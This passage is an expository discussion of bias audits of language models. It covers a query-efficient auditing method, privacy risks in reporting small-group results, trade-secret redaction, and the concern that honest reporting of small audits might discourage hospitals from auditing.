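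Collecting more evidence costs money, though better methods can reduce the cost. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the most informative queries to send to a language model. On a model with a large planted bias, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the difference in AUC between two groups to within 0.02 on average, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. On a commercial model with a much smaller gap, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The method doesn't help an auditor who lacks cases, because it requires a large existing pool of examples with known groups and outcomes.

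A detailed report can also expose private information. If a table shows that a tool rejected all four applicants from some group, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result. Auditors can publish a range for very small groups and give the exact counts to a regulator. Makers may object to revealing trade secrets, and Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details. Redaction is reasonable for a model's design, but rarely for the number of cases or the width of an interval.

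The most serious objection is that honest reporting could discourage audits. A small hospital that has to report that its audit was "too small to show" bias may look worse than one that never checked, and its managers may decide not to check next time. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring an audit from everyone who uses such a model, so that no hospital can look better by skipping one. Letting the hospital write "unbiased" instead would protect its reputation but harm the patients whom the model misses.
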